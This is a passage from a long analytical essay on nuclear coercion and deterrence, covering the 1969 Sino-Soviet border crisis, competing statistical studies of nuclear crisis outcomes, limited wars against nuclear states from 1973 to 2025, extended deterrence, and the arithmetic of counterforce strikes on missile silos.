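In 1969, five years after its first nuclear test, China had at most a few dozen warheads and no missile that could reach Moscow, while the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads. On 2 March, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, an island in the Ussuri River, and killed 31 Soviet personnel. Mao Zedong meant to deter Soviet aggression, which he had feared since the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Soviet leaders saw the ambush as aggression, and the fighting spread as far as Xinjiang, two thousand miles away.

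The Soviet Union answered with force and nuclear threats, some of which it broadcast into China in Mandarin. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer at the Soviet embassy in Washington, asked a State Department analyst over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations.

Davydov also argued that China would not retaliate against such a strike, because it would fear a much heavier Soviet blow and because the strike would weaken Mao. In the earlier arithmetic, he put the chance that anyone would order retaliation close to zero. Waltz believed that no attacker could be so sure. Davydov may have been bluffing, since sounding out foreign governments was also a way to frighten Beijing. But if his superiors agreed with him, something other than fear of Chinese nuclear retaliation kept them from attacking.

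China's size and army are most likely what deterred the Soviet Union. Preble and Ruiz cite Nikolai Ogarkov, later chief of the Soviet General Staff, who argued that a few nuclear weapons would "hardly annihilate" such a country and that China would fight on, leading to a world war. His argument would have applied almost as well if China had had no nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders may also have feared losing Vladivostok, as Waltz supposed, but Ogarkov's reported reasoning is not evidence that they did.

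China's small arsenal may even have made an attack more tempting. An American intelligence estimate of 12 August noted that the Soviet Union had reasons, chiefly the growing Chinese nuclear threat, to think that the best time to attack would be soon. This is the usual argument for preventive attack, and it can apply to a force that is alarming but still too small to deter reliably.

Moscow's threats did have some effect on Beijing, which had been resisting talks. On 27 August Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, revealed that the Soviet Union had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike, and Chinese leaders began to take the danger more seriously. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, met his Soviet counterpart at Beijing airport on 11 September. A week later Zhou wrote to ask for a mutual promise that neither side's forces, "including nuclear forces", would attack the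 other. Border negotiations opened in October.

Kroenig calls this a rare success for nuclear compellence. Preble and Ruiz reply that China gave up nothing of substance, tested two nuclear devices in late September, and then kept the Soviet Union talking for two decades. They conclude that Moscow did not compel the Chinese to do anything "they were not already inclined to do". That is hard to reconcile with their statement that China had resisted negotiating. The threats seem to have brought China into negotiations but achieved nothing more.

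It is less clear whether Soviet nuclear superiority caused China's retreat in 1969. Rachel Whitlark, a political scientist whom Preble and Ruiz quote, attributes the retreat to the credibility of the Soviet threat rather than to China's inferiority. But the threat was credible partly because China was inferior. China had so few nuclear installations that Beijing could believe Moscow might destroy them. The United States would have had much less reason to believe the same threat. To that extent, the 1969 crisis is evidence against the idea that any chance of nuclear retaliation removes the stronger side's power to coerce.

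The Soviet Union gained little from that power, and using it was dangerous. In mid-October senior Chinese leaders fled the capital. On 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history, which made an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely. At one point Chinese officials suspected that a plane bringing Soviet negotiators to Beijing was carrying nuclear weapons.

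### Counting wins

Historians can argue about any one crisis indefinitely, so political scientists have tried comparing many. Kroenig assembled 52 "nuclear crisis dyads", pairs of nuclear-armed states on opposite sides of a crisis, from about 20 crises between 1945 and 2001. Each pair appears twice, once from each side. He took the outcomes from International Crisis Behavior, a standard academic database, and counted a state as superior if it had the larger arsenal. Using a regression that estimates how each factor changes the probability of winning, he found that superior states won more often. The result held when he controlled for conventional strength and for how states enter crises. He also found some support for the idea that the side with more at stake does better.

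He analyzed the same 52 pairs again in *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, the statistical chapter of his 2018 book, and reported that superior states were more than ten times as likely as inferior ones to achieve their basic goals.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) reached the opposite conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, published in the same journal issue. They developed it in a 2017 book, whose chapter *Standoffs* gives the main figures. Their list covers 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened force if the target refused. Several states made some of the threats jointly, so the list contains 242 pairs of challenger and target. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

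| Challengers compared | Success rate with nuclear weapons or a monopoly | Success rate of the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed and non-nuclear | 20% | 32% |
| Nuclear monopoly over the target and all others | 16% | 33% |
| Nuclear-armed and non-nuclear, other factors held equal | 29% | 41% |
| The same, against non-nuclear targets only | 24% | 40% |

Nuclear-armed challengers did worse than non-nuclear ones in every comparison, but with other factors held equal the gap was not statistically significant. Sechser and Fuhrmann therefore conclude that nuclear weapons do not help a threat succeed, not that they weaken it. The number of warheads, the ratio between the arsenals and the absolute gap between them made no difference. Neither did a looser definition of success that accepted partial compliance and allowed up to 99 deaths on the target's side.

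They also looked for brinkmanship. If nuclear weapons make states bolder, nuclear-armed challengers should mobilize forces or stage shows of force more often than other challengers. Nuclear-armed challengers did so in 78% of cases and other challengers in 74%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to most kinds of coercion. A state cannot use them to seize a disputed city intact or free hostages. It could threaten to destroy the target's capital, but carrying out the threat would badly damage its relations abroad, and a state trying to coerce another seldom has enough at stake to justify that. The United States could not use its arsenal to get its diplomats out of Tehran in 1979, and Britain could not use its own to get Argentina out of the Falkland Islands in 1982. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear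 weapons may still deter, because a state defending its own survival has far more at stake.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies mostly cover different confrontations. Kroenig looked only at crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Only four of the failed threats by nuclear-armed states listed in *Standoffs* were aimed at a nuclear-armed target: three Soviet demands on China, in 1969 and 1979, and India's demand that Pakistan suppress terrorist groups in 2001. The rest include demands on Serbia, Iraq, Lebanon and Botswana. Nuclear weapons could be useless for coercing a non-nuclear state such as Serbia and still help in a crisis with another nuclear power.

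That way of reconciling them has a difficulty. If 5,000 warheads give a state leverage over an opponent with 300, they ought to give it more over an opponent with none. A defender of superiority can answer that brinkmanship needs two nuclear powers, because a crisis between them may escalate to nuclear war without anyone choosing it. Against a non-nuclear state, the nuclear power would have to use the bomb deliberately, and everyone knows it probably won't. This answer is plausible, but it limits the benefits of superiority to a small number of unusually dangerous confrontations.

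The studies also define winning differently. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85% of the entries in the crisis database contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers used American aircraft to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The database records an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States had made no demands of the Soviet Union and received no concessions from it. The database also does not separate successful threats from successful wars. Many studies count the 1991 Gulf War as an American crisis victory, but the war took place because Iraq had rejected the demand to leave Kuwait.

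Their own rule is so strict that it also produces odd results. They count the Soviet demand that China negotiate in 1969 as a failure because China agreed only after some fighting, but it would be a success under the looser rule. Cuba is not among the failures, so it counts as a full success for the United States, despite the American concession on missiles in Turkey and the promise not to invade. In a handwritten note on a letter to Fidel Castro, Khrushchev claimed that he had achieved his own goal by getting that promise from Washington.

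Even the question of who was challenging whom has no neutral answer. In H-Diplo and ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, an exchange of scholarly reviews, the political scientist Kyle Beardsley gave the example of the Cuban missile crisis, where one can call the United States the challenger because it demanded that the missiles be removed, or the Soviet Union because it sent them.

Sechser and Fuhrmann study only compellence, meaning demands for change, whereas Kroenig's data may also count a state as a winner for keeping what it already has. Near the end of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the United States, with nearly twice as many warheads as the Soviet Union, put its forces on alert, and Kroenig credits it with deterring Soviet intervention. Preble and Ruiz answer that Moscow was unlikely to risk a direct clash over Egypt and Syria whatever the nuclear balance. If they are right, American superiority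 probably did not decide the outcome. Either way, the United States was trying to prevent Soviet intervention, so the case cannot show that superiority helps with compellence.

Then there is the shortage of crises. Fifty-two pairs sound like a respectable sample, but one state's victory is often the other's defeat, and several pairs may come from a single crisis. Suppose superiority had no effect and each outcome were a coin toss. The superior side would still win 14 or more of 20 crises about 6% of the time. If a researcher treated the same 70% success rate as 36 wins in 52 independent trials, it would seem to have a probability of only about 0.4%. The evidence would look more than ten times as strong although nothing further had happened in the world. (These are invented figures, not Kroenig's results.)

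A few judgements can therefore decide the outcome. A Stimson Center commentary on the 2018 book argued that the dispute depends on a handful of crises in which leaders actually took risks, and that the Congo and Angola are not among them.

### Crises that never happen

Selection effects are the most serious problem for both sides of this debate. In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes between a superior state and an inferior one, the inferior state gives way in 60 before anyone makes a threat, because it sees that it would lose. The other 40 become crises because the inferior state cares unusually strongly about the issue or has the better army in the area. The superior state wins half of these crises, so it gets its way in 80 of the 100 disputes. A researcher who sees only the crises will count 20 wins in 40 and find no advantage.

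Sechser and Fuhrmann anticipated this and checked whether nuclear-armed states choose harder disputes. They found that 51% of those states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% for other challengers. They also pointed to easy demands that failed, such as the 1968 demand that North Korea release the USS Pueblo, an American spy ship. Their findings hardly changed when they used a model that jointly estimated the chance that a state makes a threat and the chance that the threat succeeds. These checks are useful, but a model can estimate quiet concessions only by using data on disputes that left a record.

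In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) argue that the whole debate has underrated how much states choose which crises to enter and leave. They choose according to their interests and military strength, so those that remain as a crisis escalates tend to be fairly evenly matched. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser 2026) separates these crises from threats that surprise the target before it can back out. When both sides have chosen to stay, they argue, nobody can predict the winner beforehand, and the result depends on the signals the two exchange during the crisis. If so, we should expect a weak statistical link between arsenals and victories even if arsenals influence which disputes become crises.

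Selection can also mislead in other directions. Beardsley pointed out that ambitious states and states in dangerous surroundings are more likely to build nuclear weapons. Their ambitions or enemies may affect how their threats turn out, and anyone who simply compares states with and without the bomb will attribute that effect to the bomb.

Reanalysis has weakened the case for superiority. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reworked Kroenig's 2013 study and found that its result did not survive reasonable changes in the coding and the statistical model, and that the study had substantially understated its uncertainty. They found too little evidence to link superiority with crisis outcomes and emphasized a secure second-strike capability instead. Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin went further in their 2023 article, "The Disadvantage of Nuclear Superiority". As Preble and Ruiz summarize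 this line of research, a large lead in very unequal crises either brings no benefit or backfires, because the weaker state fights harder when its survival is at stake.

The fragility of these results doesn't prove that superiority has no effect. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (Bell and Macdonald 2019) suggests that the findings keep changing because nuclear crises work in different ways. Superiority may matter in some crises and be useless in others, in which case the average effect will depend on which crises the researcher includes.

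### What a cheaper war might buy

Preble and Ruiz would not expect better statistics to help. They regard each crisis as a unique event, shaped by people and accidents that will never recur, and think it a mistake to draw general laws from so few cases. There is much to be said for this view, but they also write that history "consistently shows" superiority to be useless. That is itself a general law, so their objection applies to it too.

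Preble and Ruiz raise more substantial objections to the theory itself. Superiority is hard to measure, because a count of warheads leaves out their accuracy, their vulnerability and the quality of the command system, and a lead that neither side can detect can hardly frighten an opponent. Two nuclear states may not even know which of them is ahead, which Preble and Ruiz say was true of India and Pakistan when they fought over Kargil in 1999. They also borrow Sechser's argument that if the larger arsenal always made its owner more resolute, and both sides knew the balance, the weaker one would concede at once and there would be no crises to study.

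That last argument defeats only the simplest version of the theory. Resolve may also depend on the stakes, and each side may not know how resolute the other is, as in Powell's model of brinkmanship. The nuclear balance could then be one influence among several, and crises would still occur. Kroenig's interest in destroying enemy weapons is also consistent with his interest in counting dead civilians, though Preble and Ruiz see another contradiction there because the two call for different targets. A state that destroys more of the enemy's weapons expects fewer of its own people to die.

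This is the basis of the strongest argument for superiority. The earlier leader, who stood to gain 1 or lose 99, would run a risk of up to 1%. If his opponent's superiority halves what the opponent would lose, to 49.5, the opponent will run a risk of almost 2%. If the danger rises slowly, the leader whose limit is 1% should give way first, even if both want to avoid war.

The stronger side loses this advantage if the issue is worth three times as much to the weaker side. The weaker side's limit then rises to 2.9%, and it outlasts its opponent. States defending their own territory or survival will often have that much more at stake. This would explain how a real advantage could exist without showing up in a comparison of arsenals and outcomes.

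The advantage also depends on how much damage superiority prevents. In a roundtable on the 2018 book published by H-Diplo and ISSF, a network for scholars of diplomacy and security, Charles Glaser argued that once both sides can devastate each other, a threat to kill more of the enemy's people than it can kill of yours adds very little. After tens of nuclear explosions on major cities, differences in the size of the attack are likely to be "illusory". In the arithmetic, a lead that reduced the stronger side's loss from 99 to 90 would raise the highest risk it would accept only from 1% to 1.1%, and no leader can estimate the danger of a crisis that precisely.

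Kroenig replies that the expected damage from nuclear war still varies a good deal between states, as it certainly did in the early 1960s. By American estimates, carrying out the 1961 war plan would have killed far more Soviets than Americans. Khrushchev therefore had more to fear than Kennedy, which fits Trachtenberg's reading of Soviet caution. China was even more vulnerable in 1969. By the same reasoning, a lead in warheads was much less of an advantage once the superpowers had hundreds of missiles in silos and submarines.

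So the claim that numbers make no difference beyond a small force is too strong if "small" means a few dozen weapons that an enemy might destroy, like China's in 1969. It is much more plausible for a force that can survive an attack and destroy many cities. Preble and Ruiz themselves set the requirement at that level. They call for weapons that could withstand a first strike, cyberattack and missile defences and still do unacceptable damage, which is much more than Bundy's one bomb on one city.

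If weapons beyond that point help so little, something else must explain why the United States pursued them. The political scientist Alexandre Debs, whom Preble and Ruiz cite, suggests that building them was politically safer. Crises are so rare and complicated that voters and allies cannot tell which nuclear policies work, so they judge leaders by whether they follow the accepted one. A president who accepted fewer weapons than the Soviet Union had would have looked careless, even if the difference had no effect on any crisis.

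## What does the chance of nuclear retaliation fail to deter?

Cuba and Zhenbao stopped short of full-scale war, but states without nuclear weapons have gone to war with nuclear powers many times. *Tempting Fate* (Avey) cites a standard list with 16 such wars between 1945 and 2010, and 19 between non-nuclear states. These totals exclude disputes that never became wars, and nuclear powers started some of the 16, as China did when it invaded Vietnam in 1979. *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts* (Paul, 1995) counts ten significant wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and finds that the non-nuclear side began five of them.

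### Why retaliation for a lesser attack is hard to believe

The chance of nuclear retaliation can fail to deter a limited attack, such as the seizure of an island or a strip of desert, because the victim still has nearly everything to lose. After a massive nuclear strike, it would already have lost much of what it could protect by holding back. If the attacker or its ally has nuclear weapons, a nuclear reply could lead to the destruction of the victim's cities. Even against a non-nuclear attacker, Avey argues, a nuclear reply may ruin the disputed territory, harm neutral neighbours, bring new enemies into the war and encourage other states to build nuclear weapons. Paul stresses the nuclear taboo, an unwritten rule against using nuclear weapons that every government has observed since 1945. An attacker can expect its enemy to follow this rule unless the enemy's survival is in danger.

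In the earlier arithmetic, all this lowers *r*, the chance that someone orders retaliation. If a leader's break-even chance is 1% and he puts the chance of a nuclear reply to a limited attack at 0.1%, his expected loss from retaliation is only about a tenth of his expected gain. A larger or better-protected arsenal does little to change this, because the limited attack isn't aimed at the weapons.

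Avey concludes that a state with a weak army can fight a nuclear power more freely than a state with a strong one, because the weaker state poses less of a threat and so gives its enemy less reason to use nuclear weapons.

### Egypt and Syria, 1973

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in the Sinai and the Golan Heights, which Israel had occupied since 1967. By one account that Paul cites, Israel had 20 to 25 nuclear weapons. Moshe Dayan, its defence minister, had not expected the Arab states to start a war before the early 1980s, and had thought Israel's nuclear capability would probably help deter them until then.

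President Anwar Sadat of Egypt knew about Israel's nuclear weapons. He wanted a shock that would draw the United States into negotiations, and he told Soviet officials that he needed to gain "only ten centimeters" of land east of the Suez Canal. He promised Syria that his army would advance to the mountain passes deeper in the Sinai, but privately ordered it to take a strip six to ten miles wide. About 90,000 Egyptian soldiers and 850 tanks crossed the canal in the first two days. Early in the war, Sadat sent word to Israel through Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, that he did not intend to widen the fighting.

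An Egyptian military official later recalled "some gambling that Israel would not go nuclear unless we crossed their borders". He added that Egypt neither planned to cross them nor had the power to. An American National Security Council memorandum written during the war similarly predicted that Israel would probably use an atomic bomb before it gave up its 1967 borders. Egypt also expected the superpowers to restrain Israel.

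It is hard to tell how much Israel's nuclear weapons limited the attack, since Egypt was too weak to attempt much more, as Avey accepts. Israel also may not have understood that the attack was limited. An article in War on the Rocks notes that Dayan reportedly spoke of the "end of the third temple", which suggests that he feared for Israel's survival. Syria's attack came closer to Israel proper. According to one account that Avey quotes, Syrian troops halted on 7 October to signal that they would go no further. But they may have been unable to go on, since they had failed to reach the Jordan River bridges before Israel counterattacked.

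Sadat did not keep to his own limits either. When Syria was close to collapse, he ordered an advance towards the passes, and Israel beat it back. William Quandt, who had served on the National Security Council staff, later wrote that an Egyptian breakthrough there might have led Israel to make a nuclear threat. Nuclear use was far from plausible when the attack began, but it might have become plausible if Egypt had done better.

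### The Falkland Islands, 1982

When Argentina's military rulers invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, they did not expect Britain to fight. Their diplomats in London and New York predicted sanctions and a break in relations. Britain had also decided to withdraw HMS *Endurance*, its only semi-permanent naval presence in the area. Argentina planned to seize the islands, leave a garrison of 500 to 700 men and negotiate.

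The decision to invade is therefore a poor test of nuclear deterrence, because leaders who expected no military response had little reason to fear a nuclear one. Their decision to stay is more informative, because they kept fighting after Britain sent a fleet, reportedly with nuclear depth charges aboard, and they sank several of its ships. Paul reports that the junta considered whether Britain might use nuclear weapons and judged it highly improbable. It thought that Britain would face the world's anger for breaking the taboo, and that the United States and the Soviet Union would step in to prevent it. The war never threatened Britain itself, so it stayed far below any plausible nuclear threshold.

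Ward Wilson includes both wars in his case against nuclear deterrence. In *Ward Wilson Wednesdays Part 3* (Wilson 2013), he recalls an early hope that a nuclear arsenal would make a country entirely safe. The wars refute that hope, but Bundy's claim was much narrower.

### The stability-instability paradox

When both sides have nuclear weapons, fear of nuclear war may make smaller wars safer to start. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. Michael Krepon's *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) traces the idea to the British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart, who suggested in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb made limited war more likely to the extent that it made full-scale war less likely. Most writers instead credit the American political scientist Glenn Snyder, who discussed the idea in a 1965 essay. Krepon notes that Snyder added, "but one could argue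 precisely the opposite."

*India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (Kapur 2005) shows why the argument can support either conclusion. In Cold War Europe, NATO feared an attack by the Soviet Union, which also had the stronger army. If the Soviet Union could be confident that a war would stay conventional, it could expect to win. The United States therefore tried to make nuclear escalation more likely. It stationed troops in Europe who would be caught up in any invasion, and short-range nuclear weapons that NATO would have to fire or lose to the invading army. The Soviet Union never invaded. Kapur thinks these measures worked, but Moscow may never have wanted to invade, and we can't tell which explanation is right just from the fact that it didn't.

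Pakistan is the dissatisfied state in South Asia, and its forces are weaker than India's. If a war were sure to stay conventional, India could answer a small incursion with a full-scale invasion and win within months. The danger that an invasion would lead to nuclear war protects Pakistan. Kapur concludes that *instability* at the nuclear level makes limited attacks possible there.

Suppose India would gain 5 by winning a full-scale war against Pakistan and lose 99 if the war became nuclear. India will hold back if it thinks the chance of such a war becoming nuclear is above about 5%. Now suppose both governments put that chance at 10%, and Pakistan thinks there is only a 5% chance that India would respond to a limited attack by invading anyway. The limited attack then carries a 0.5% risk of nuclear war, which is low enough for Pakistan to accept for a gain of 1. The prospect of nuclear war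 makes Pakistan's limited attack safer by deterring India from invading.

### From Kargil to May 2025

In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir and occupied mountain positions near Kargil. They took Indian-held territory 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a 150-kilometre front. More than 1,000 people died in the fighting. According to The Express Tribune's *India's Kargil moment*, General Pervez Musharraf, the head of Pakistan's army, and his aides thought India would be too afraid of nuclear escalation to retaliate.

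They were half right, because India fought hard to recover the heights but did not send its forces across the Line of Control. Kapur attributes this restraint to the danger of nuclear war, and Gerchicoff also considers nuclear deterrence the best explanation for why the conflict did not become a full-scale war. India also had a diplomatic motive. *Limited Conflicts Under the Nuclear Umbrella* (Tellis, Fair and Medby, 2001) describes how India won foreign support by presenting itself as a responsible nuclear power. It also found that Pakistanis generally saw little use in repeating Kargil, but still valued nuclear weapons as protection against a violent Indian response to other operations in Kashmir.

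Pakistan's nuclear weapons now deter India less than they did. Bangladesh Post's *India-Pakistan conflict tests the limits of nuclear deterrence* recounts that India struck suspected militants in Pakistani-administered Kashmir in 2016 and a site just inside Pakistan proper in 2019. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, it attacked targets in Punjab, the Pakistani heartland. The first strikes, on 7 May, were against what India called "terrorist infrastructure". India's director general of military operations telephoned his Pakistani counterpart that day, according to The Caravan's *Vermillion Lines* (2025). Pakistan struck back, and the fighting grew to include drones, cyberattacks and naval manoeuvres before a ceasefire on 10 May.

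India evidently expected Pakistan to treat the strikes as less than an invasion, and it was right. Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* notes that Pakistan's doctrine aims to deter threats at every level of conflict, but it did not deter these strikes. Two days after the ceasefire, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that India would not tolerate nuclear "blackmail". *India's New Counter-Terror Doctrine*, from the Singapore research institute ISAS, takes this to mean that Pakistan's nuclear weapons will no longer stop India from striking terrorist bases.

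Modi's confidence may be partly due to luck. If each of the four confrontations from 1999 to 2025 had carried a 5% chance of nuclear war, India and Pakistan would still have had an 81% chance of avoiding one in all four. Sood warns in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* that they may need outsiders to help them find a face-saving way to stop.

### Ukraine and Iran

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with drones smuggled in by lorry, damaging or destroying long-range bombers. Russia had been using such aircraft to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, but they are also part of its nuclear forces. Under its published policy, Russia may use nuclear weapons in response to attacks that would undermine its ability to retaliate.

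Ukraine therefore came closer to a declared threshold than Egypt or Argentina had. But the raid did not strike Russia's land-based missiles or submarines, so it was far from disarming Russia, and Russia replied with conventional weapons. Ukraine was also fighting for its independence, and the surveys described earlier suggest that many Ukrainians would accept a considerable nuclear risk to keep it.

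Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel in April 2024, and more missiles in October 2024, June 2025 and 2026. Each time, Iran was responding to Israeli attacks on its territory, its officials or its allies. Israel's nuclear weapons would have had to deter Iran from retaliating, which is harder than deterring it from starting a war. Israeli and allied defences shot down most of the missiles, and the damage never threatened Israel's survival.

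The National Interest's *The Crumbling Edifice of Conventional Deterrence* cites the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 as evidence that nuclear deterrence is of little use without strong conventional forces. But Israel could hardly have made a believable nuclear threat against a group based among two million civilians a few miles from Israeli towns.

In *Nuclear Opportunism*, Park extends the stability-instability paradox to wars in which one side has no nuclear weapons. He argues that the nuclear balance between the two sides' backers keeps such a war from spreading worldwide but still allows a long and brutal conventional war. His argument fits Ukraine, whose Western supporters have sent weapons but not troops to fight. It fits Iran less well, since no nuclear power had promised to defend it and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

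### Why allies want more than a chance

Extended deterrence requires a state to risk its own cities for another country's. Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would "trade New York for Paris" (D'Ambruoso, 2023, *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence*), and France built its own bomb. Rudolf, in *US Nuclear Deterrence Policy and Its Problems*, describes a more recent fear that Russia might quickly seize territory in eastern Europe, leaving NATO to choose between going to war and accepting the loss.

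Suppose there is a 5% chance that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend an ally. An attacker whose break-even chance is 1% will be deterred, but the ally still sees a 95% chance that the promised retaliation would not come. Denis Healey, a British defence secretary in the 1960s, said that 5% credibility was enough to deter the Russians but that reassuring the Europeans took 95%.

The ally cannot know the attacker's break-even chance. If a 5% chance of retaliation is enough to deter the attacker, the ally is safe even if it doesn't feel safe. But an attacker frightened enough to accept a 21% risk would not be deterred by 5%, and the war would be fought on the ally's land. Even certain retaliation might come too late to save the ally.

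Governments therefore take extra steps to reassure their allies. After withdrawing most of its short-range nuclear weapons from Europe in the early 1990s, the United States kept 160 to 200 bombs in five NATO countries. Rudolf writes that these bombs no longer had a real military function but still symbolized the American guarantee. Barnett points to the hundreds of thousands of American troops stationed abroad as another sign of commitment.

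Barnett's objection that existential deterrence does nothing for allies is strongest against Turner's proposal. Under that plan, as Barnett describes it, governments would keep their warheads in storage and could use them only to answer an attack on their own territory. Bundy had two answers to this objection. In 1979 he argued that nobody could know that a major war in Europe would stay conventional, and that this doubt protected the allies. In 1982 he and three other former officials urged NATO to consider renouncing the first use of nuclear weapons and to strengthen its conventional forces. The 1982 proposal suggests that he did not want Europe's defence against a conventional attack to depend on nuclear weapons alone.

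D'Ambruoso makes an argument much like Bundy's first one, though not as a defence of Bundy. He pointed out in 2023 that Russia had not openly attacked any NATO country and had even been wary of striking Ukraine's supply lines at their source, although the supplies were helping to push its army back. He thinks the fear that a war might get out of control is often enough to deter. But Russia also had conventional reasons for caution, since it was struggling against Ukraine alone and could expect to do worse against the whole alliance.

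### Which claim do these wars refute?

These wars refute the belief that a nuclear arsenal protects a state from any kind of attack. They do not directly test Bundy's claim, which was chiefly about deliberate nuclear attack, because no attacker in them used nuclear weapons or tried to disarm a nuclear power. They are stronger evidence against Waltz, whom Paul cites for the view that uncertainty about whether a conventional battle might turn nuclear should prevent attacks on nuclear-armed states.

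A defender of the broader belief could reply that the attackers all stayed below the nuclear threshold. That reply is good only if someone identified the threshold beforehand, because otherwise any war that stayed conventional would seem to confirm the theory. It works fairly well for Egypt, whose officers apparently had Israel's 1967 borders in mind as the threshold. It works less well for Ukraine, which hit part of Russia's nuclear force after Russia had publicly warned others not to undermine it.

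The Egyptian official's word "gambling" also counts against the narrow claim, because it suggests that Egypt saw some chance of a nuclear reply and attacked anyway, since its leaders found the loss of the Sinai intolerable. If a government will run a small nuclear risk to recover territory, then not just any chance of retaliation is enough to deter. Bundy's defenders can still argue that a nuclear first strike is different because the victim would be far more likely to retaliate, but that argument depends on the chance being large.

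## Can an attacker remove the doubt about surviving weapons?

Bundy and Waltz thought that no attacker could be sure of preventing retaliation, and they took this doubt almost for granted. The doubt arises because the attacker may not know where some of the weapons are, how accurate its own missiles will be in a war, or whether the victim's commanders will still be able to communicate. But an attacker can reduce this ignorance with money, spies and better technology.

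### Six hurdles

Wohlstetter complained in 1958 that almost everyone, from Winston Churchill to the leaders of both American parties, thought the balance of terror was automatic. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* he listed six hurdles that a force must clear to strike back:

1. It must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost, without dangerous accidents or false alarms.
2. It must survive the attack.
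3. Leaders must decide to retaliate and get the order to the weapons.
4. The bombers or missiles must have the range to reach enemy territory.
5. They must get past fighters and missile defences.
6. They must destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation.

A weapon with a 70% chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles has only a 17% chance of clearing them all. Measures that help at one hurdle often hurt at another. Submarines are hard to find, but also hard to send orders to after an attack on communication centres. Small missiles are easy to move, but carry fewer decoys to confuse the enemy's defences. Spreading bombers across more airfields gives the attacker more targets, but is very expensive. Wohlstetter put the cost of a heavy bomber squadron at perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and that of a missile that might destroy it at $16 million. Even allowing for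 missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

He used the same kind of reasoning against Rovere, who had imagined ten American bombers facing ten thousand Soviet missiles. Wohlstetter put the bombers at ten separate sites, in shelters that would survive unless they were inside the bomb crater. He still estimated the chance of one surviving at about one in a million. The chance is so low because the attacker can fire a thousand missiles at each bomber, so a 1.5% chance of a direct hit per missile is enough. With ten missiles per bomber, each bomber would have an 86% chance of surviving. Wohlstetter had refuted Rovere's example, but he had not shown that ten well-protected weapons are always useless.

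Some military writers trusted deterrence because so much about nuclear war was uncertain. Wohlstetter answered that they were confusing the victim's uncertainty with the attacker's. American ignorance about the accuracy of Soviet missiles would not deter Soviet leaders, who had tested the missiles. An attacker can also watch its rival's forces for years and choose the day when they are weakest.

The victim may not know that the attacker is no longer in doubt about surviving weapons. In 1956 the Nobel laureate Patrick Blackett published an analysis of the nuclear balance in which he thought it unlikely that anyone could make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. The Americans had found a way, but it was still secret, and Wohlstetter thought the discovery invalidated Blackett's calculations.

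### From one silo to twenty

Lieber and Press, two American political scientists, argued in 2006 that the United States was close to being able to disarm its rivals. In a 2009 article that Boyd quotes, they put the chance of destroying all 20 of China's silo-based intercontinental missiles at "well above 95 percent".

Analysts usually build such an estimate up from a single warhead. Let R be the distance within which the explosion would destroy the silo. Let C be the circular error probable, the radius of the circle around the target in which half of all warheads would land. The chance that a warhead that works properly destroys the silo is then

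1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

One warhead has a 50% chance of destroying a silo if R equals C, and about a 94% chance if R is twice C. The attacker can fire several warheads at each silo, which then survives only if they all miss. If the misses are independent, the chance of survival is each warhead's chance of missing, multiplied together. The chance of destroying the whole force is found by multiplying the chances of destroying each silo.

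To have a 95% chance of destroying all 20 silos, an attacker needs about a 99.7% chance of destroying each one. The same multiplication made Kaysen's raid of 1961 look so difficult, but an attacker with accurate missiles and plenty of warheads can reach 99.7% on paper.

The paper result depends heavily on accuracy. Blair and Chen (2006), in *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy*, pointed out that public estimates of missile accuracy vary by 30% or more, because the real figures are secret, and that Lieber and Press had used optimistic ones. Lieber and Press allowed for missiles missing by up to 20% more in wartime. If the peacetime estimate was also wrong, Blair and Chen argued, the total error could be 40 to 50%. The table shows how much this could matter if R is twice the estimated C and the attacker fires three working warheads at each silo. (These are illustrative figures, not ones from either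 side of the dispute.)

| Actual C | One warhead destroys its silo | Three warheads destroy it | All 20 silos destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 94% | 99.98% | 99.5% |
| 20% larger | 85% | 99.7% | 94% |
| 50% larger | 71% | 97.5% | 61% |

Firing extra warheads does little to overcome a fault that the missiles share. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a whole class of missiles has a guidance fault that testing did not find. Its warheads may then all miss, so firing more of them at each silo will not raise the chance of destroying it much above 95%. Nobody has ever fired hundreds of nuclear missiles in a war, so no attacker can rule out such a fault from experience.

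Even if Lieber and Press were right about the silos, a 95% chance of success leaves a 5% chance that at least one missile survives. The risk of losing a city is then 2.8%, as in the earlier arithmetic for a single hidden weapon. That would still deter the calm leader, whose break-even chance is 1%, but not the frightened one, who would accept 21%. If "well above 95 percent" means 99%, the risk falls to about 0.6%, which is too low to deter even the calm leader.

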